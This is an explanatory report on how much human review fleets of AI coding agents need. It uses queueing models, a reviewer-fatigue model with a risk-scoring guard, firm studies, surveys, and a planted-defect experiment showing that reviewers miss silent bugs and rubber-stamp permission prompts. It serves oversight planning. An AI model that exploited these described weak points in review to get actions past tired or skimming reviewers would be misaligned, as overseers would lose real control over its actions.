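4. The arrival rate multiplied by S is the share of time that the reviewer is busy, which is the utilization. So T = utilization × T + S, and therefore:

time in system = review time ÷ (1 − utilization)

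With 10-minute reviews, the average change takes 10 ÷ 0.3 = 33 minutes to get through review at 70% utilization, 100 minutes at 90% and 200 minutes at 95%. The reviewer spends 10 of those minutes reviewing it, and the rest is waiting time. Three more changes every ten hours are enough to raise utilization from 90% to 95% and double the average time.

This makes underestimating demand more harmful than it looks. A planner who aims for 80% utilization expects each change to take 50 minutes. If 15% more changes arrive than expected, utilization rises to 92% and the time per change rises to 125 minutes. If 25% more arrive, utilization reaches 100%, and the queue keeps growing until someone adds reviewers or slows the agents. Errors of that size would be small compared with those in the software estimates described earlier.

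The formula can also be used to find the capacity needed to meet a target time. Reviews took 12 minutes each for the fleet that needed 40 hours of first-round review a day. If each reviewer has a separate queue and changes should be finished within an hour on average, utilization can't exceed 80%, since 12 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 60 minutes. The team then needs 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50 hours of capacity a day, or a little over six full-time reviewers instead of five.

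These are long-run averages, which a busy queue reaches slowly. At 95% utilization with 10-minute reviews, reaching them can take several working weeks. A team that starts with an empty queue may have a good first week and wrongly conclude that it can keep up.

### Uneven arrivals and shared queues

The formula is exact under its assumptions, but agents' work rarely fits them perfectly. Suppose a reviewer receives 40 changes a day that take an average of 10 minutes each. That is 400 minutes of work in a 480-minute day, or 83% utilization, however the changes arrive. If they arrive evenly, one every 12 minutes, and each takes exactly 10 minutes, the reviewer finishes each before the next one comes, so the time in system is 10 minutes. With random arrivals and review times, the formula gives 60 minutes. If the agents work overnight and all 40 changes are waiting in the morning, the average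 change is finished 205 minutes into the day.

A morning backlog matters a lot if the agents can't continue without approval, but it may not matter if nobody needs the changes before the evening.

Variation in review time also lengthens the wait. For random arrivals, the average wait before a review begins is:

wait = review time × utilization ÷ (1 − utilization) × (1 + v²) ÷ 2

Here v is the standard deviation of review times divided by their mean. At 90% utilization, with reviews averaging 10 minutes, the average wait is 45 minutes if every review takes the same time. The basic formula assumes v is 1, which gives a wait of 90 minutes. If the standard deviation is 15 minutes, v is 1.5 and the wait is 146 minutes. A few very long reviews can therefore delay everything behind them, even if the total hours stay within the budget. Sending large changes to a separate reviewer would shorten the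 wait for small ones.

Sharing a queue helps more. If several reviewers take the next change from one common list, nobody sits idle while a colleague has a backlog. The table gives the average minutes from arrival to the end of review, again for 10-minute reviews with random arrivals and review times:

| Utilization | One reviewer | Two sharing a queue | Five sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 33 | 20 | 13 |
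| 80% | 50 | 28 | 16 |
| 90% | 100 | 53 | 25 |
| 95% | 200 | 103 | 45 |

Five reviewers who share a queue can run at 95% utilization and still finish work sooner than five with separate queues at 80%. But this assumes that they can all review any change equally quickly. If unfamiliar code makes reviews take 12 minutes instead of 10, a team that planned for 90% utilization is at 108%, and its queue grows without limit. Sharing a queue probably works best among reviewers who know the same code.

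### Fan-out: how many agents one person can supervise

The queue formulas assume that new work keeps arriving however long the queue is. An agent that has to wait for approval produces nothing in the meantime, so the cost of a busy reviewer is idle agents. Researchers who studied robots met this problem long before there were coding agents. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, meaning how long it can work usefully without attention. The number of robots one person can handle is the fan-out:

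fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If an agent works alone for 50 minutes and then needs a 10-minute review, the fan-out is 50 ÷ 10 + 1 = 6, because the other five agents can keep working while the person reviews one agent's work. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* describes how to measure the quantities in a closely related equation, so that researchers can estimate the effort of an interaction from the number of robots a person keeps active.

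The limit of six agents holds only if they finish in perfect rotation. If working and review times vary at random, again with exponential distributions, each agent waits an average of about 14 minutes for its review to begin. The reviewer is busy 81% of the time, and the six agents finish about 4.8 tasks an hour instead of 6.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argued that predictions of how many drones one operator can control have to include such delays, because waiting can make the whole system fail. They corrected the fan-out formula by counting waiting along with interaction. Corbin, Kunzi and Yue (2009), in slides about the paper, list three kinds of delay:

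- Interaction wait is the time the operator needs to understand a problem, solve it and carry out the solution.
- Queue wait is the time a drone waits while the operator deals with other drones.
- Situation-awareness wait is the time before the operator responds to a new situation.

In the example, adding the 14-minute queue wait to the 10-minute review lowers the fan-out from 6 to 50 ÷ 24 + 1, or about 3. If the reviewer also takes 10 minutes to notice each finished task, the fan-out falls to about 2.5. These lower numbers make sense for drones, since a drone that waits too long for instructions may be lost, but they are probably too strict for coding agents. A fourth, fifth and sixth coding agent would together still add about two finished tasks an hour, and an idle agent usually costs little. Many coding agents can also start another task while the last one waits for review, in which case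 the limit is the reviewer's hours rather than the fan-out.

Reorientation may take more time for reviewers who have other work. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which developers took 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption while fixing bugs, and 30 to 60 minutes during work on architecture or security. Suppose a developer stops fixing bugs eight times a day to do a 10-minute review. The reviews take 80 minutes, and the recovery takes another 80 to 120. If the developer did all eight reviews together, they would need to recover only once, but the first change to arrive might wait most of the day. A log of review times would show 80 minutes either way, so a budget based on it could miss more than half of the time that reviews take from the developer's day.

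### Turan's model of a tiring reviewer

In all the models so far, the hundredth review of the day is as good as the first. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) drops that assumption. Software called a guard gives each action an agent proposes a risk score from 0 to 100. The operator sets a threshold, and actions that score below it run automatically while the rest go to a person.

The person catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews reaches a fixed capacity, and after that becomes less reliable:

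reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − capacity)

Reliability stays between 0.2 and 1. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 has a 100% chance of catching a dangerous action in the 25th review, 80% in the 35th, 50% in the 50th and 20% from the 65th onward.

Dangerous actions can therefore get through in two ways. If the operator sends too few to the reviewer, the guard lets dangerous ones run. If the operator sends too many, the reviewer tires and approves them. Turan tried different thresholds on a set of 125 actions and looked for the escalation rate at which the fewest dangerous actions got through:

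| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions missed at that rate | Missed if everything goes to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every capacity, sending all actions to a person did worse than sending 64% or 72% of them. A harmless action uses up as much of the reviewer's attention as a dangerous one, so leaving out the lowest-scoring actions keeps the reviewer more reliable on the rest.

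The best rate is still far above the reviewer's capacity. Even for a reviewer who starts to tire after 10 reviews, it is 64%, or 80 of 125 actions. In the model, an exhausted reviewer still catches one dangerous action in five, while an action that runs automatically gets no check. The best rate therefore depends heavily on this floor of 0.2. Turan assumed the floor, the capacities and the speed of the decline without human data, and describes the result as a consequence of these assumptions, not a finding about people.

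The 125 actions don't resemble an ordinary day's work either. Turan chose many of them because they were hard to judge, such as installing a package or deploying to a test environment, and labeled 83 of the 125 (66%) as needing approval or a block. In ordinary work, a far larger share of actions would probably be harmless, so the best escalation rate would likely be lower if the guard could tell harmless actions from dangerous ones. This guard couldn't do so reliably, and to catch every dangerous action it had to send nearly all the safe ones to a person too.

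Review demand also depends partly on who decides what counts as risky. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions in three roles. In the cautious role it marked 45 actions as safe, and in the pragmatic role 87. An operator who followed the cautious labels would send 80 actions to a person, more than twice the 38 sent under the pragmatic labels, even though the agents and their tasks would be the same.

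The model has one reviewer, who never takes a break, and its result changes if several people share the work. If five people with a capacity of 25 each split the 125 actions equally, they would catch everything, and sending every action to a person would be the best policy. With a capacity of 10 each, it would take 13 people.

Fatigue can also limit how high a team's utilization should be. Suppose reviewers start fresh each morning and have a capacity of 25. At 90% utilization, someone who does 10-minute reviews completes 43 in an eight-hour day. By Turan's formula, the reviewer has a 64% chance of catching a dangerous action in the last review, and misses about 8% of dangerous actions over the day if those actions are spread evenly. At 70% utilization, the reviewer completes 33 reviews and misses about 2%. Five people sharing a queue could finish each change within 25 minutes on average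 at 90% utilization, so a team that considered only waiting times would have no reason to add a sixth reviewer.

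## What firms' records show after agents arrive

The queue and fatigue models depend on how much work arrives and how long each review takes, but they mostly use assumed values for both. Firms that already use coding agents have records from before and after the agents arrived, which show how these quantities changed. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studies such records from hundreds of firms.

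Chen and Stratton's data come from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. The data combine staff records, calendars, use of AI tools, activity on the code platform GitHub, and tasks from Jira, a program teams use to list their work. A Jira task, or "issue", counts as resolved once its code is in live use. Chen and Stratton could therefore follow work from the first lines of code to the finished feature. They estimated the effects of agents separately from those of older AI assistants, which suggest code while a programmer works.

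### How the study isolates the effect of agents

A difference-in-differences design compares the change in adopters' output with the change in other firms' output over the same period. Subtracting the other firms' change helps account for growth that might have happened without agents. Comparing changes rather than levels helps account for early adopters that may have been more productive all along.

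In a hypothetical example, firm A adopts agents in March. Its developers submit 100 pull requests a week in February and 140 in May. Firm B, which hasn't adopted agents yet, goes from 100 to 110 over the same months. The estimated effect of agents is 40 − 10 = 30 pull requests a week. The design is "staggered" because firms adopt at different times. When firm B adopts agents in September, the researchers compare it with firms that still haven't adopted them, then average the results over all adopters.

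The estimate is right only if firm A would also have grown by 10 without agents. Chen and Stratton think this kind of assumption is plausible because firms need time for security checks, legal approval and small pilots before they can use a new tool. The time this takes varies widely between firms, for reasons that may have little to do with how fast they are growing. The assumption would fail if firms tended to buy agents just before starting a large project.

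### More code and slower review

The August 2026 version of the study covers 718 firms, with data up to March 2026. The November version covers 655 firms and 720,542 engineers, with data up to August. Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026) summarizes the November results. The August version's review figures come from an AI-written article in Pipeline Mag, *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026). The August abstract does confirm that reviews took longer, drew more comments and led to more revisions.

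| Change after a firm adopts agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Time in review | +49% | +56.1% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |
| Resolved Jira issues | No significant change | +13.7% (borderline) |

Assistants had much smaller effects than agents. In the August version, assistants raised lines of code by 12% and pull requests by 5%, but neither increase was statistically significant.

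The estimate for finished work changed the most between versions. In August, Chen and Stratton ruled out an increase of more than 12%, but their November estimate is 13.7%. Agents may have improved during the five extra months, or the change in the sample of firms may have raised the estimate. In the August version, they also tested whether finished issues had become larger, which would hide some of the gain, and found no sign that they had.

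An earlier version, which covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, found no significant increase in features shipped. At that time, Jellyfish reported that pull requests were moving through the process faster. A planner who relied on that report would have expected review to speed up, but the later data show that it slowed down.

In the November version, time in review runs from submission to approval. The wait for a reviewer grew by 59.9%, and the review itself, once someone had started it, took 58.5% longer. (A total can't grow by less than both of its parts, so these are probably separate estimates from slightly different sets of pull requests.)

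The wait could have grown much more. Under the simple queue formula, 35.7% more pull requests would have more than doubled the wait for a reviewer who had been at 50% utilization. A reviewer at 80% would have gone to 109%, and the queue would have grown without limit. The formula is only a rough guide because real reviewers have other work and choose when to review, but it suggests that firms put more hours into review. Chen and Stratton's estimates support this, with labor spent on review rising by 43.4% and labor spent on coding falling by 22.7%.

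Bug reports per developer did not change significantly. This is consistent with reviewers catching the extra mistakes, though the number of bug reports can stay flat even when serious failures increase.

### Why old review times give too low a forecast

Review demand seems to have grown at these firms because more pull requests arrived and each one took more work to review. A planner who multiplies the old minutes per review by the new volume leaves out the extra work per pull request.

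Suppose a firm's reviewers handled 1,000 pull requests a month at 12 minutes each, which took 200 hours. If the number of pull requests rises by 35.7%, the old 12 minutes give a forecast of 271 hours. Nobody at these firms timed the reading, but three figures from the November version can stand in for the change in effort:

| Figure used | Minutes per pull request | Hours a month | Shortfall of the 271-hour forecast |
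|---|---|---|---|
| Total review labor (+43.4%) | 12.7 | 287 | 5% |
| Comments per pull request (+38.6%) | 16.6 | 376 | 28% |
| Time from start of review to approval (+58.5%) | 19.0 | 430 | 37% |

The figure in the last row is probably too high because, like the time to merge in the pull-request studies, it includes waiting, such as the time the author takes to make a correction the reviewer asked for.

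The first row may be too low because it describes the labor firms supplied, and the longer waits suggest they supplied less than the work needed. It is also an estimate, since GitHub doesn't record how long anyone reads. The comments row doesn't measure time, though more comments usually mean more work. A forecast based on the old minutes is therefore too low on all three measures, but a planner can't tell from the study whether to add 5% or 60%.

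Some of the extra work came from second reviews. According to Pipeline Mag, the share of pull requests in which a reviewer requested changes rose from 13% to 25% in the August version. If those shares apply to every round of review, the average pull request needed 1 ÷ (1 − 0.13) = 1.15 reviews before agents and 1 ÷ (1 − 0.25) = 1.33 after, an increase of 16%. With 23% more pull requests, total reviews rise by 43%.

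The size of pull requests didn't change significantly in the August version, so reviewers didn't simply have more lines to read. Agents' drafts may contain more mistakes, or firms may have made their approval rules stricter. A junior engineer told Chen and Stratton in an interview that senior engineers had to start approving AI-generated code after such code caused outages. Only one senior engineer on that project could approve changes, and this person looked at the junior engineer's work about once a week. A planner knows the firm's own approval rules in advance, but needs a trial to find out how good the agents' drafts are.

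Pull requests grew at Meta, where lines of code per diff rose by 106% in a year, as Houck (2026) reports in *What are code reviews even for?*. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that studies of AIDev, the public collection of pull requests described earlier, disagree on whether agents make changes larger or smaller and whether they increase review effort. The results depend on which agents and repositories the researchers include, so a firm that borrows a figure from one of these studies could get even the direction of the effect wrong.

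Authors also spend time on review. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) reports that the average change at Google takes its author about 60 minutes of active work between sending it for review and submitting it. If an agent wrote the change and can answer the reviewer's comments itself, people save some of that hour. If the person who assigned the task has to answer them, the rework could take more time than the review.

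### From code written to software released

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied individual developers by combining public GitHub records of more than 100,000 of them with Microsoft's data on which AI tools they used. They compared three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until they finish a task.

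By 2026, so many developers were using AI privately that it was hard to find a clean comparison group. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a developer from the same calendar week one year earlier who had been similarly active in the previous 12 weeks. They ran the same test on coding tools that don't use AI, to check that the method didn't produce gains where none should exist.

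The effects of adopting all three generations of tools were large for code and much smaller for finished software:

| Measure | After adoption, as a multiple of before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Saved changes to code ("commits") | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Pull requests rose by 150% in the study by Demirer and colleagues, compared with 35.7% in the Harvard study by Chen and Stratton. Chen and Stratton count everyone at a firm that adopts agents, including people who rarely use them, while Demirer and colleagues follow developers who adopted the tools themselves. Those developers also worked on public projects, where habits differ from those inside companies. Still, a planner whose whole team will use agents should probably test the budget against an increase in pull requests much larger than 35.7%.

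Pipeline Mag gives newer figures for the same study, covering more than 500,000 developers. Commits rose by 240%, projects by 80% and releases by 30%. Coding activity grew more than in the May version, but the gain in releases was the same.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines AI output with human effort. The model's central number is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. At zero, more of one is useless without more of the other, as with left and right shoes. At very high values, either can replace the other. Their estimate is 0.25, which is close to the zero case.

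A simplified version with equal weights shows what 0.25 means. Here X is the amount of code, H is the human effort that goes into checking and releasing it, and both start at 1:

output = (½ × X^−3 + ½ × H^−3)^(−1/3)

The elasticity of 0.25 gives the exponent of −3, because (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3. If agents double the amount of code and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and adding more code can't raise it further. But with ten times as much code, 20% more human effort raises output by almost 20%.

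In this model, adding agents without adding people soon brings no further benefit. An operator planning to double a fleet should therefore estimate how many of the additional changes people will have time to check.

The 0.25 is weaker evidence about review specifically, because Demirer and colleagues inferred it from how the gains shrink between stages, and the human work at those stages also includes combining changes, planning features and preparing releases. A release can contain more than it used to, so a count of releases may understate the gain. The data leave out most software that companies build for internal use, and the researchers could judge quality only indirectly.

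Chen and Stratton used their own model to project output over the next five years. According to Woodruff, output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review stays at its present pace. If review speeds up as fast as coding, output rises by 341.4%. These projections depend on the model, but they show how much the two researchers think review could hold back output.

### Teams and firms behind the averages

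A firm's average can be a poor guide to any one team. *Speeding up code review with `small-change`* (2026) reports that the average engineer at Imprint merges four times as many pull requests as two years ago. Two teams merge ten times as many as they did then, and one engineer merges 25 times as many as the average engineer did then.

Suppose a firm has ten teams that all started with the same number of pull requests. Two teams now produce ten times as many and the other eight produce 2.5 times as many, so the average increase is fourfold. If the firm gives every team enough reviewers for a fourfold increase, eight teams have more reviewers than they need and two can review only 40% of their work.

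The eight teams can't easily lend each other reviewers. In the November version of Chen and Stratton's study, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews. So a firm may have enough reviewer hours in total but too few people who understand the part of the code where the agents are busiest.

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied one software company over 28 months, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company nearly reached that target in the tenth month.

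Developers' pull requests rose gradually, by about 12% when they first used AI and then, with practice, to about 1.5 times the earlier level. A planner who budgeted for the rest of the year from the first month's demand would have missed most of that growth. The added pull requests were also larger than earlier ones, unlike those in the August version of the Harvard study.

Each reviewer ended up with about twice as many pull requests. Chen and Stratton found longer reviews with more comments, but at this company people increasingly approved changes without comment, and automated review covered a growing share of the work. Murphy-Hill (2026) found in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* that reviewers at another large company also report a heavier burden.

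Review times logged after agents arrive can mislead a planner, because reviewers may have spent fewer hours than the work needed. If reviewers who used to spend 12 minutes on each change now have to review twice as many in the same total time, the log will show an average of six minutes per review, even if each change still needs 12.

Six minutes of review may be enough, since the company's developers did not have to undo or fix merged changes more often than before. But some faults take longer to appear, and He and colleagues describe the company as an unusually favorable place for AI, with no limits on how much its developers could use the tools. Another firm might not be able to halve its review time as safely.

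### Approval rates and staffing ratios

Approval rates are easier to find than review times, but they don't show how much rework or review time was needed. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which maintainers merged 84% of agents' pull requests. A planner can't assume that only the other 16% needed rework, because a merged pull request may have gone through three rounds of correction first. An approval can also take half an hour or two seconds. The same merge rate could come from careful reviewers and good agents, or from reviewers who approve almost anything.

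The rate also depends on the stage at which it is measured. It is much lower than 84% in the SWE-chat data on developers' sessions with coding agents. Bhati reports that in an early set of 6,000 sessions, only 44% of the code that agents wrote survived into the developers' commits. People had discarded or rewritten the rest before any colleague could review it.

A developer working beside an agent throws away some of its work before review, and code review logs don't record the time this takes. An unattended fleet may have nobody to do this filtering, so reviewers would receive some of the work that the developer would have thrown away. If so, figures from supervised agents overstate an unattended fleet's approval rates and understate its review times.

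Robotaxis are the most obvious comparison outside software, because remote staff help cars that get stuck. But the number of cars per assistant doesn't reveal the assistant's workload, which limits its use as a guide to the number of agents per reviewer. Suppose an operator has one assistant on duty for every 40 cars. If each car needs help for one minute every hour, the assistant is busy for 40 minutes of every hour. If each car needs that help only once every four hours, the assistant is busy for ten.

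The ratio of one assistant to 40 cars leaves out most of the staff. Keeping one assistant on duty day and night takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time people. The 40 cars therefore need about one employee for every ten cars, not counting holiday cover or the crews who collect cars that can't move.

Remote assistants handle only exceptions that arise during trips, whereas code reviewers approve every change before it joins the shared code. The comparison is closer for a fleet of agents that asks a person only about unusual actions.

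### The missing link to agent settings

Firms and developers choose when to adopt agents, which makes it hard to separate the effect of agents from the reasons for adopting them. At the company that He and colleagues studied, early adopters submitted nearly two standard deviations more pull requests than their colleagues before they used AI. Comparing users with non-users would have counted that difference as an effect of the tools. The researchers instead compared developers with their own past, but they still couldn't determine the exact size of the effect because the developers had decided for themselves when to start using AI and how much to use it.

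*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by using the timing of firms' contract reviews, which affected when they adopted GitHub Copilot. If that timing is unrelated to a firm's need for programmers, comparing early and late reviewers comes closer to an experiment. But the study measures hiring and employment, so it has no figures for the time people spend checking code.

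Even a perfect estimate of what happens when a firm adopts agents would not be enough to predict how many review hours a particular model, set of permissions or approval rule will require. Chen and Stratton measure whether and when a firm adopted agents. The records used by He and colleagues show which tool each developer used and how heavily, but not which model the tool ran.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues come closest to studying settings. They looked for files that teams store with their code to configure AI tools. The simplest files contain rules and coding standards, while others define specialized agents or describe how several agents should work together. They sorted each repository by its most advanced kind of file, then compared what happened after the repositories adopted agents.

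Commits rose by 28% to 38% whether or not a repository had such files. But among repositories where agents were the first AI tool, cognitive complexity (a measure of how hard code is to follow) rose by 53% without the files and 27% with them. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose 1.7 times as much without the files as with them.

Code that is harder to follow probably takes longer to review, so a planner has some reason to expect a lower review load from a fleet with written rules. That expectation is not a safe basis for cutting the budget. Teams that write such rules may be more disciplined in other ways or use better models, and Denisov-Blanch and colleagues treat the result as a hypothesis to test. They also did not measure reviewers' time, only the code.

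None of these studies links an individual agent's settings to hours of review, but a firm could start collecting that information with little effort. The company in He and colleagues' study already labeled pull requests that AI had created, and by the end about 90% carried the label. If the label also named the model, the permissions and the approval rule, and reviewers timed a sample of their work, the firm could compare review time across configurations.

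## What reviewers report and what they catch

Firms' records show when someone approved a change, but not how carefully they read it or what they missed. In surveys, reviewers report how the work is going, and experiments with planted errors test what people catch.

### Reported load and pressure

Murphy-Hill and three colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational company that gives its staff wide access to AI tools. In July and August 2026 they surveyed other developers there and analyzed 2,590 responses. The median respondent reported reviewing code for 6 to 10 hours a week.

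At that rate, the fleet of 25 agents that needs 200 hours of first-round review a week would take all the review time of 20 to 33 developers. In practice it would need more people, since these developers already review their colleagues' code.

Of those asked, 62% agreed that keeping up with the volume and pace of review had been difficult over the past six weeks, and 18% disagreed. Compared with the time before authors used AI, 56% found it harder to keep up and 22% found it easier. The survey also asked how often particular problems came up:

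| Problem | Happens at least half the time | More often than before AI | Less often than before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull request was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| Felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| Review was less thorough than wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| Poor explanation cost extra time | 34% | 42% | 25% |
| Description lacked needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Code looked right but was subtly wrong | 27% | 40% | 26% |

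Descriptions have improved, probably because agents write them readily, but this hasn't made up for the other problems.

Of the respondents, 56% also said that review left them more mentally drained than before, while 24% disagreed, and 53% said they had less patience and focus for review. These answers support the assumption in Turan's model that reviewers tire, but they don't show how quickly a tired reviewer starts to miss errors.

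Only 9% of the 28,130 developers who received the survey gave usable responses. The true share could be lower than 62% if struggling developers were keener to answer, or higher if they were too busy to. The comparisons with the past also rely on respondents' memory.

The interviews reflect an unusually heavy load, because the researchers chose 17 of the 24 interviewees from the most active reviewers in two very large code repositories. Some interviewees complained that the same mistakes kept appearing and that authors didn't properly address their comments, but survey respondents reported both problems less often than before AI. A planner who asks only the busiest reviewers may therefore think review is going worse than it is.

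Most interviewees gave their weekly review hours and number of pull requests, which imply very different times per review:

| Interviewee | Review hours a week | Pull requests a week | Minutes per pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
| P5 | 1–2 | 30 | 2–4 |
| P4 | 6–10 | 100 | 4–6 |
| P1 | 6–10 | 40 | 9–15 |
| P10 | 6–10 | 10 | 36–60 |
| P17 | 3–5 | 3 | 60–100 |

Three of these people reported the same 6 to 10 hours, but one reviewed ten times as many pull requests in that time as another. Fourteen interviewees gave a single number of pull requests. Their median review time, calculated from the middle of each range of hours, is about 22 minutes per pull request, nearly twice the 12 minutes in the fleet example. These are rough figures from a few people, and they don't show whether the fast reviewers had easier changes or read them less carefully.

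LeadDev, which publishes for engineering managers, found similar results in a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, 325 of whom finished it (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders*). Review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in software delivery according to 45% of respondents. Two thirds said pull requests had grown, and 38% said review had slowed down since they adopted AI, while 25% said it had sped up.

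CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the LeadDev survey and benefits if firms believe that their human reviewers can't keep up, so the 45% deserves some caution. The finding about larger pull requests is easier to trust because Murphy-Hill and colleagues found the same thing without that sponsor.

In the LeadDev survey, 82% of respondents said developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But 58% said they understand the intent of such code though not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. So we can't assume that a person who approved a change understood it.

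Reviewers say they want to check agents' work more closely than people's. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 239 practitioners answered the same questions about pull requests written by people and by AI. About 61% said they need more evidence before approving AI-written ones. If they were still unsure at the end of a review, 19% said they would block a person's pull request and 44% said they would block an AI's.

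If reviewers acted on these answers, a planner who had timed reviews of colleagues' code would have to allow more time for reviewing agents' code and for rework. But at the company that He and colleagues studied, people increasingly approved changes without comment as the volume grew. What reviewers say they need may be a better guide to review demand than what they do under pressure, though neither measures it.

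### A test with planted defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people check an agent's code. Each of 36 participants used a coding agent to write six short Python functions, for jobs such as adding up members' bills. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The code had to pass automatic checks before they could hand it over, and the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions.

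For each participant, the agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed the automatic checks in two. In the other two, it had a silent defect, an error that the checks didn't detect. For example, the code in the billing task ignored refunds. A participant could find this error by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should add up to zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. The rate varied enormously between tasks, while confidence hardly changed:

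| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class times | Merges back-to-back classes as if they overlapped | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Attendance | Drops members who attend a second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Equipment | Keeps a machine's first reading, not its latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Waitlist | Keeps the first request listed, not the earliest made | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
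| Tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Billing | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix the defect. Asking reviewers whether they are sure about an approval would therefore be a poor way to find out if they had enough time.

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three aspects of oversight:

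- Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked the work. The study measured it by their ratings of their own confidence and thoroughness.
- Behavioral oversight is what people visibly do to check the work, such as reading the code, running it on new examples or questioning the agent.
- Effective oversight is whether they find and fix the defect.

Participants did some checking beyond the required automatic checks in 65 of the 71 cases. They tested a risk specific to the task in only 40 cases, and produced evidence that revealed the defect in 35. They recognized the defect in 30 of those 35 cases and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects, one through a general check and one by reading the code. A log of clicks and test runs would have shown activity in nearly every case, including most of those where the defect survived.

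Reviewers' ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful than their confidence ratings, but only for comparing one person's reviews with each other. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, almost a point more thorough on the one they fixed. But someone who generally gave high ratings wasn't necessarily more thorough than someone who gave low ones.

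Participants also spent longer on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect, averaging 10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8 minutes where they missed it. The average over all 71 cases was 7.8 minutes. A planner who took this overall average from a log would allow 28% less time than the successful cases took on average.

Part of that gap reflects repair work rather than extra scrutiny, because participants who found a defect then had to fix it and test the code again. The times also include instructing the agent. So the experiment doesn't show that five more minutes would have helped a participant find a defect they missed, but it does suggest that an average over good and bad reviews underestimates the time good ones need.

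Reviewers who knew Python better also fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Frequent users of AI agents did no better than other people. The percentages are imprecise because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but they are still a reason to count only competent reviewers' hours as review capacity. A firm that fills a gap in its review budget with people who don't know the language well may meet the budget but catch far fewer errors.

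The 39% comes from participants checking short pieces of code in a laboratory, so it isn't an estimate of how many errors professional reviewers catch. At least one participant put in less effort because the tasks felt unimportant. On the other hand, a third of the tasks contained a silent defect, and after the first three tasks participants saw how their solutions had performed. The share of defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, perhaps because some had started to look for traps.

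### Work that review logs leave out

A code review log starts when someone submits a change, so it leaves out the time that the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues spent writing instructions, planning with the agent and occasionally watching it run.

The work before a run can be substantial. One developer called the agent's instruction file the most important asset in the project and described "constantly maintaining, improving, and iterating" it. Another wrote the key part of the code by hand when the agent's plan kept missing the point. Attempts to correct an agent during a run often failed, and one developer had to stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start again.

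Developers also split large jobs into small ones, partly because small changes are easier to review. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this is why few developers watched their agents closely. An operator who moves from short, carefully prepared tasks to long, unattended ones may save preparation time, but reviews will probably take longer.

Newer evidence suggests that many people do step in while agents run. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions and oversight. About 69% of those 107 said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary, while 40% said they let agents run with little monitoring. People could choose both answers, and someone who steps in once a month might have chosen the first. A planner therefore can't tell from the survey how many hours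 people spend watching agents.

Many agents also pause to ask permission, for example to run a command or change a file. Answering these requests is review too, but it usually happens in the agent's own window, so the code review system doesn't record it.

These short decisions can add up. If each of 25 agents asks for permission 20 times a day and a person needs 15 seconds to judge each request, reviewing them takes about two hours a day. If the person clicks "allow" after two seconds, it takes 17 minutes. A schedule that allows only 17 minutes would leave no time to read the requests.

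In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers think the true share is probably higher. They also cite a report that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its permission prompts. The rate could be that high because most requests are harmless or because most people have stopped reading them, so an operator can't use it to decide how long a decision should take.

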